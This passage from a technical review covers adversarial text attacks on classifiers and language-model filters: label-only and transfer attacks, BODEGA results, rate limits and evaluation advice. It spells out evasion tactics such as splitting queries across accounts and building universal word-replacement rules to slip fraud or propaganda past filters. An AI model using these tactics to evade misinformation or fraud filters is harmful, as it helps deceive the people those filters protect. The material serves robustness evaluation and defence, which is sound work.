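Attacking a commercial model directly is harder if the service returns only a label, because TextFooler and Charmer use confidence scores to choose their next edit. *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that needs only the label. It replaces words with random synonyms until the label changes, then resamples the replaced words to bring the text closer to the original. The search favours fluent, similar texts and counts how often each position flips the label. These counts partly replace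 confidence scores. Guo and colleagues report that LBA outperformed earlier label-only attacks on six models, including BERT, Llama 2 and GPT-4o.

*PivotAttack* starts from the original text instead. Liang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) designed it to look for a small set of words S with a high value of

p_S = P(f(z) = f(x)),

where z is a random variant of the text x that keeps every word in S. In the review fragment "shaping one great character interaction throughline", keeping "great" and "character" was enough to make the prediction stable. The attack then replaces those words. With at most 100 queries per text, Liang and colleagues found that prompted models were highly vulnerable and fine-tuned ones more robust. They tested Qwen2.5-1.5B both ways and Gemma 3 with prompts only. This supports the idea that fine-tuning explains some of the gap between Llama 2-Chat's poor results and those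 of the fine-tuned Llama models. Their entailment tests, which included MultiNLI, used only BERT.

On MultiNLI, some recent evaluations of large models reuse altered texts made in advance. *Decomposed Trust* (2025), a study of compressed language models, uses one such collection, which includes TextBugger and TextFooler examples. The FireBERT experiments showed that such tests can make a model look more robust than it is. When Gupta and colleagues attacked GPT-2 XL directly, TextFooler nearly always changed its answer.

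No one appears to have published a direct DeepWordBug, TextFooler or Charmer attack on GPT-5 or the flagship models released in 2026, on either IMDB or MultiNLI. The available tests of recent models use other kinds of changes. *Training-Free versus Training-Based Intent Classification in LLMs* (2026) tested whether classifiers could still recognise maths problems after GPT-4o had disguised them. GPT-5 was correct on 98% of problems with altered wording, 98% with altered structure, and 64% when the text imitated a different genre, such as a bug report. The smaller GPT-5-Nano scored 93%, 64% and 34%. GPT-4o rewrote whole texts and did not search for the wording most likely to fool each model, so these scores do not show how accurate GPT-5 would be under TextFooler.

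*JevAdvBench* (2026) tests Jev, a model trained to make decisions with well-calibrated confidence. It reports that the usual changes to a text's form, such as added sentences and synonyms, "barely move" Jev. The benchmark's attacks instead target the content, and the attacker writes the description of the situation that Jev has to judge.

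## What does the gap between clean and attacked accuracy mean for a classifier in use?

Accuracy under attack describes a situation in which someone tries to alter every input and can query the classifier freely. Most classifiers in use receive mainly ordinary text. If attackers alter a share q of the inputs, overall accuracy is

(1 − q) × clean accuracy + q × accuracy under attack.

The BERT classifier that Hou and colleagues attacked with TextFooler had 92.3% clean accuracy on IMDB and 11.8% accuracy under attack. Its overall accuracy would be 91.5% if attackers altered 1% of the reviews it receives, and 84.3% if they altered 10%. A film studio that uses the classifier to estimate how many viewers liked a film could tolerate attacks on 1% of the reviews, because they would shift the estimate by less than one percentage point even if they all pushed in the same direction.

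### When the attacked inputs are the ones that matter

Overall accuracy is much less useful for a filter, because the people it is supposed to stop are the ones with a reason to attack it. Suppose a fraud filter has the same two accuracy figures and receives 10,000 messages, 100 of them fraudulent. Without an attack, it misses about 8 frauds and wrongly blocks about 762 honest messages. If the fraudsters alter all their messages, it misses about 88 frauds, but overall accuracy falls only from 92.3% to 91.5%. If a missed fraud costs 100 times as much as a wrongly blocked message, the total cost of errors rises about sixfold.

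The example assumes that an attack works equally well on both classes, but that isn't always true. Jin and colleagues found it easy to make a classifier label real news articles as fake, but much harder to make it accept fake ones as real. TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy on their fake-news benchmark to 19.3%. If half of the articles were fake, BERT could still have caught as many as 39% of the fake ones. Average accuracy over both classes can therefore overstate the threat to a filter.

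The gap between clean and attacked accuracy can understate the threat, because an attacker may need only one success. If each scam message has a 20% chance of getting past the filter and a fraudster sends ten different messages, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, assuming the attempts are independent.

*Verifying the robustness of automatic credibility assessment* (Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion, 2024) introduced BODEGA, a benchmark that simulates attacks on misinformation filters. Its four tasks are to recognise news articles from strongly partisan sources, sentences that use propaganda techniques, claims that the supplied evidence refutes, and social media threads that start with a rumour. The attacker knows the filter's general design and training data, and sees its confidence scores, but has no access to its weights.

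BODEGA includes an untargeted and a targeted version of each attack. In the untargeted version, any change in the classifier's answer counts as a success. In the targeted version, which is closer to what a propagandist wants, the attacker starts only with non-credible texts that the classifier correctly flagged and tries to get them accepted.

The benchmark also rates how well a successful attack preserves the text. For an original x and altered version x′, the score is

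success × meaning similarity × (1 − d(x, x′) / length of the longer text),

where success is 1 or 0 and d is the edit distance. Meaning similarity comes from BLEURT, a network trained to judge how closely two sentences match in meaning. The table gives untargeted results for two of the tasks, averaged over a recurrent network, BERT and two sizes of Gemma, a language model from Google.

| Attack | Kind of edit | News articles: success | News articles: score | News articles: queries | Propaganda: success | Propaganda: score | Propaganda: queries |
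|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | Characters | 33% | 0.25 | 391 | 26% | 0.20 | 27 |
| BAE | Words | 60% | 0.36 | 589 | 21% | 0.14 | 33 |
| TextFooler | Words | 77% | 0.34 | 793 | 72% | 0.41 | 62 |
| BERT-Attack | Words | 90% | 0.56 | 910 | 72% | 0.46 | 76 |
| PWWS | Words | 79% | 0.37 | 2,052 | 74% | 0.46 | 132 |

After 26 attempts on one propaganda sentence, BERT-Attack changed "Despite the hysteria of the left" to "Given the hysteria of the left". The recurrent network classified the original as propaganda with 95% confidence and the altered sentence as not propaganda with 55% confidence. The change alters the logic of the sentence but leaves the emotive language in place, so the text would still serve a propagandist.

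DeepWordBug preserved meaning best and changed less than 1% of the characters in the news articles, but it succeeded much less often than most of the word-level attacks. BODEGA's tests did not include a thorough character-level search such as Charmer, so they don't show that misspellings are a minor threat to these filters.

The success rates also don't directly measure how much misinformation the classifiers miss, because they made many mistakes before the attack. On the news articles, BERT had an F-score of 0.75, which combines the share of non-credible texts caught with the share of flagged texts that were non-credible. Some untargeted "successes" must therefore have corrected a wrong answer. Still, an attack that changes 90% of a filter's answers must also get many non-credible texts accepted.

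Rumour threads were the hardest to attack, and even the best methods changed only a little over 60% of the classifier's answers. Przybyła and colleagues suggest that each post in a thread offers further clues to the thread's credibility, so an attacker has to make many changes. A larger model did not solve the problem, as some attacks were up to 27% more successful against Gemma than against BERT.

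### Hiding the confidence scores

A service that returns only a label, such as "accepted" or "blocked", hides the confidence scores that guide TextFooler and most other attacks. Chen, Xiao and Liang (2026), in *OASIS*, tested how well word-level attacks work without these scores. They allowed 1,000 queries per text, capped changes at 10% of the words, and required a sentence similarity of at least 0.9.

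Their method runs three existing attacks in turn on the original text until one succeeds:

1. HQAAttack starts from a heavily altered version that already changes the label, then improves the replacement words while keeping the new label.
2. VIWHard uses a separate model to identify important words, so it spends no queries on ranking them.
3. TextHacker records which edits changed the label and uses this history to choose the next ones.

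Chen and colleagues chose this sequence using BERT and MR, a dataset of short film reviews, then applied it unchanged to other models and benchmarks. The table shows how often it succeeded.

| Benchmark | DistilBERT | Qwen2.5, fine-tuned | Qwen2.5, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film-review sentences) | 44.8% | 42.0% | 48.7% |
| AG News (news topics) | 36.8% | 41.2% | 60.4% |
| Yahoo (ten topics) | 61.2% | 56.5% | 51.5% |
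| Yelp (customer reviews) | 75.1% | 64.2% | 40.1% |

Yelp is the closest of these benchmarks to IMDB, since its reviews are fairly long and express an opinion. An attacker who saw only labels overturned three quarters of DistilBERT's correct answers on Yelp. TextFooler, which uses confidence scores, overturned 93% of BERT's correct answers on the same benchmark, but it replaced an average of 13.9% of the words, more than the new study allowed. The new study's stricter limit on changes probably explains some of the difference in success.

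The 10% cap on replaced words also explains part of the attacks' lower success rate on SST-2, since it allows only one replacement in a 19-word sentence. DistilBERT's prediction still changed on almost half of the sentences.

Against DistilBERT, combining attacks raised the success rate by only one to six points over HQAAttack alone. Some of Chen and colleagues' evidence for combining attacks is also puzzling. Against the fine-tuned Qwen2.5 on Yahoo, HQAAttack alone succeeded on 55.8% of texts, but a different sequence that began with HQAAttack and added two more attacks succeeded on only 49.5%. Additional attempts should not undo earlier successes, so the two figures may come from different samples or settings.

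Hiding the scores may also do little to stop character-level attacks on short texts. A single character edit is enough to fool BERT on most MultiNLI pairs, and an attacker who sees only labels could find one that works by trying them all. For a hypothesis of 60 characters and an alphabet of 60, this takes at most 121 × 61 = 7,381 queries. The attacker would usually need fewer, especially if several edits work.

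### Limiting the number of queries

Rate limits slow a search like this. Suppose a service lets each account check 100 texts a day. TextFooler's average of 1,134 queries per IMDB review would take one account 12 days, or one day if split across 12 accounts. Its 78 to 86 queries per MultiNLI pair would fit within one day's limit. The limit would protect long texts much better than short ones.

On short texts, a limit of 100 queries a day would hinder a thorough character-level search more than a typical word-level attack. Charmer tests about 1,300 versions of a 60-character hypothesis to choose one edit, which would take about two weeks under that limit. Character-level attacks are more dangerous than TextFooler on MultiNLI when queries are unlimited, but they could lose this advantage under a strict limit.

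Simpler character-level attacks use fewer queries per text but also fail more often. An attacker with many messages may care more about queries per success, which is the average number of queries divided by the success rate. For the news articles in BODEGA, this is about 1,200 for DeepWordBug, 1,000 for TextFooler and 1,000 for BERT-Attack. For the propaganda sentences, it is about 105, 86 and 106, respectively. DeepWordBug's low query count per text therefore gives this attacker no clear advantage.

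Przybyła and colleagues point out that some services might allow very few submissions in a given period and others many more, so BODEGA records the number of queries without restricting it. A query limit does not slow an attacker who experiments on their own model. Chauhan and colleagues' method, for instance, prepares its texts this way and then needs only 20 queries.

### Examples made against another model

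An attacker who prepares texts on a substitute model needs them to fool the target model too. In Jin and colleagues' tests, this transfer was much more common for sentence pairs than for film reviews. BERT's clean accuracy was about 90% on both IMDB, which contains film reviews, and SNLI, which contains sentence pairs. BERT scored 88% to 90% on IMDB examples that TextFooler had made against older networks, but only 59% to 68% on SNLI examples made the same way.

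A likely reason is that TextFooler stops as soon as the substitute model changes its answer. A long review still contains many clues to the original opinion, and another model may give them more weight. In a short hypothesis, the replaced word may be one that every model relies on. An attacker relying on transfer could keep editing after the substitute's answer changed, which would probably make the examples transfer better but also make them easier to notice.

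The choice of substitute model also affects how well an attack transfers. In *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020) measured how well word-level attacks transfer between 63 models on AG News and MR. For each pair of models, they took 500 examples that had fooled one and counted how many also fooled the other. The table gives average results for AG News with PWWS. The BERT family consists of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT.

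| Examples made against | Share that fooled recurrent networks | Share that fooled convolutional networks | Share that fooled the BERT family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent networks | 44.8% | 35.3% | 19.0% |
| Convolutional networks | 34.3% | 44.2% | 16.9% |
| BERT family | 35.7% | 34.8% | 39.6% |

An attacker targeting a BERT classifier thus does about twice as well with a substitute from the same family. Such a substitute is easy to choose because, as Przybyła and colleagues note, developers tend to adopt popular designs. Keeping the exact model secret may therefore offer limited protection.

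Yuan and colleagues changed one property of the models at a time to find out which differences reduce transfer. Their baseline was the transfer between two copies of the same design trained from different random starting points. With PWWS on AG News, the results differed from this baseline by an average of 29 percentage points when the models split text differently (into characters, word pieces or whole words), 20 points when they had different architectures, 9 when they used different word vectors and 7 when they had different numbers of layers.

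A genetic attack gave the same order, but all four differences were between one and three points. How much the tokenizer matters for transfer therefore depends heavily on the attack. These results cover only word replacements, so they don't show how well misspellings transfer between BERT and RoBERTa, whose tokenizers split words differently.

An attacker can improve transfer by fooling several substitute models at once. Yuan and colleagues used an evolutionary search to select a small group of models and attacked their average prediction. They then turned the resulting examples into general replacement rules and used them to produce news items that fooled all 63 models. In one item, "keep tax cuts" became "preserve tax cuts" and "President Bush" became "Chairman Bush". Anyone with such rules can alter a new text without querying any model.

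There is less evidence on whether misspellings or replaced words transfer better. *VertAttack* (Rusert, 2024) compares BERT-Attack with TextBugger on 1,000 short Rotten Tomatoes reviews. The BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa classifiers had an average clean accuracy of 86.3%. BERT-Attack reduced this to 9.5% when it attacked each classifier directly and to 66.5% when the examples were generated against one of the other two. TextBugger reduced it to 33.5% and 78.1%, respectively.

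These averages suggest that BERT-Attack keeps more of its strength when transferred, but two of the TextBugger figures are probably misprints. For examples made against BERT, the table lists the same transfer results for TextBugger as for BERT-Attack. If TextBugger's average is 72.6%, as printed, both attacks keep about 26% of the damage they do directly, but if it is 78.1%, TextBugger keeps only 16%. TextBugger also replaces some words, so even a corrected table wouldn't isolate the effect of misspellings.

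Rusert's own attack writes influential words vertically, one letter per line. It transferred better than the other two attacks, leaving an average accuracy of 47%. A filter that resists misspellings and synonyms may still fail if an attacker finds another way to write a word.

### What changes when the model is updated

Mein and colleagues found that fine-tuning BERT again on the original data can make an attacker's existing examples less effective. Misinformation filters probably need frequent updates to keep up with the news, so attackers can't rely on the same text working indefinitely. But they can search for new examples after each update, and on MultiNLI about half of their old ones may still work.

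An update can also make a classifier easier to fool without a visible loss of clean accuracy, so a developer who checks only clean accuracy could miss the change. Turbal and colleagues tested the effect of an extra fine-tuning stage. A BERT classifier for gender bias had 76.8% clean accuracy without the stage and 76.5% after extra training on political bias, but its accuracy under TextFooler fell from 29.3% to 17.3%. The attack success rate rose in 11 of the 12 comparisons for the smaller BERT and in all 12 for the smaller RoBERTa.

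The two measures of robustness can also point in opposite directions. Let C be clean accuracy and s the attack success rate, with C′ and s′ the values after an update. Accuracy under attack rises whenever

C′ / C > (1 − s) / (1 − s′).

Accuracy under attack can rise even if attacks succeed more often, provided that clean accuracy improves enough. This happened when Turbal and colleagues fine-tuned the medium-sized GPT-2 on hate speech and then on gender bias, and attacked it with A2T.

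| GPT-2 medium | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra stage | 74.3% | 24.2% | 56.3% |
| With the extra stage | 80.7% | 27.1% | 58.8% |

Clean accuracy rose by a factor of 1.086, while the share of correct answers that survived the attack fell by a factor of 1.040, from 75.8% to 72.9%. Per 1,000 texts, the classifier started with about 807 correct answers instead of 743, and the attacker overturned about 219 instead of 180, leaving 588 correct answers instead of 563.

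Turbal and colleagues describe such a model as less robust overall, even if its accuracy under attack improves. That is reasonable if robustness means how well the model keeps its correct answers. But someone choosing between these two classifiers should prefer the second, because it is more accurate both with and without this attack. The success rate is more useful for detecting new weaknesses introduced by an update, which a gain in clean accuracy could hide.

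### What to report before release

An evaluation should report clean accuracy, attack success rate and accuracy under attack on the same texts, separately for each class. For a filter, the most important result is the share of harmful texts it still catches when their writers try to evade it. Developers can then combine the class results with estimates of how many users will attack and how much harm each kind of error does.

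Character-level and word-level attacks need separate results, because a defence against one may do nothing against the other. They also need somewhat different checks:

| Item | Character-level attacks | Word-level attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks to run | A cheap one, such as DeepWordBug, and a thorough one, such as Charmer | One that uses near-synonyms, such as TextFooler, and one that uses a language model, such as BERT-Attack |
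| Limits to state | Edit distance, permitted characters, and whether the attacker may change spaces and first letters | Minimum similarity of words and sentences, and the largest share of words replaced |
| Random comparison | The same number of random typos | The same number of random synonyms |
| Human check | Whether an edit has changed a number or produced a different real word | Whether a sample of successful texts still deserves its original labels |
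| Existing protection | An attack on the complete system, including any spelling corrector | An attack on the complete system, including any detector |

The evaluation should show accuracy at several query limits, for example 20, 100 and 1,000, and state whether the attacker saw confidence scores or only labels. A single result with unlimited queries doesn't show how much a rate limit would help. Results for transferred examples should be in a separate column because they measure the threat from an attacker who has no access to the classifier. They don't replace a fresh attack on the classifier, which should be repeated after every update.

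When several attacks are run on the same texts, the evaluation should also report how many texts the classifier still labels correctly under every attack. Two attacks that each succeed on 50% of texts could together succeed on anywhere from 50% to 100%, depending on how much their successes overlap. An attacker can try both, so the 50% average could understate the risk.

Harmful texts are often rare, so a test set that reflects ordinary traffic may contain too few of them. If 1% of messages are fraudulent, a sample of 1,000 contains about ten, and one more miss lowers the catch rate by about ten percentage points. Even with 200 fraudulent messages and a catch rate of 12%, the margin of error is still about 4.5 points. Developers therefore need to add more harmful examples to the attack test, then use the expected share of such messages to calculate overall accuracy.
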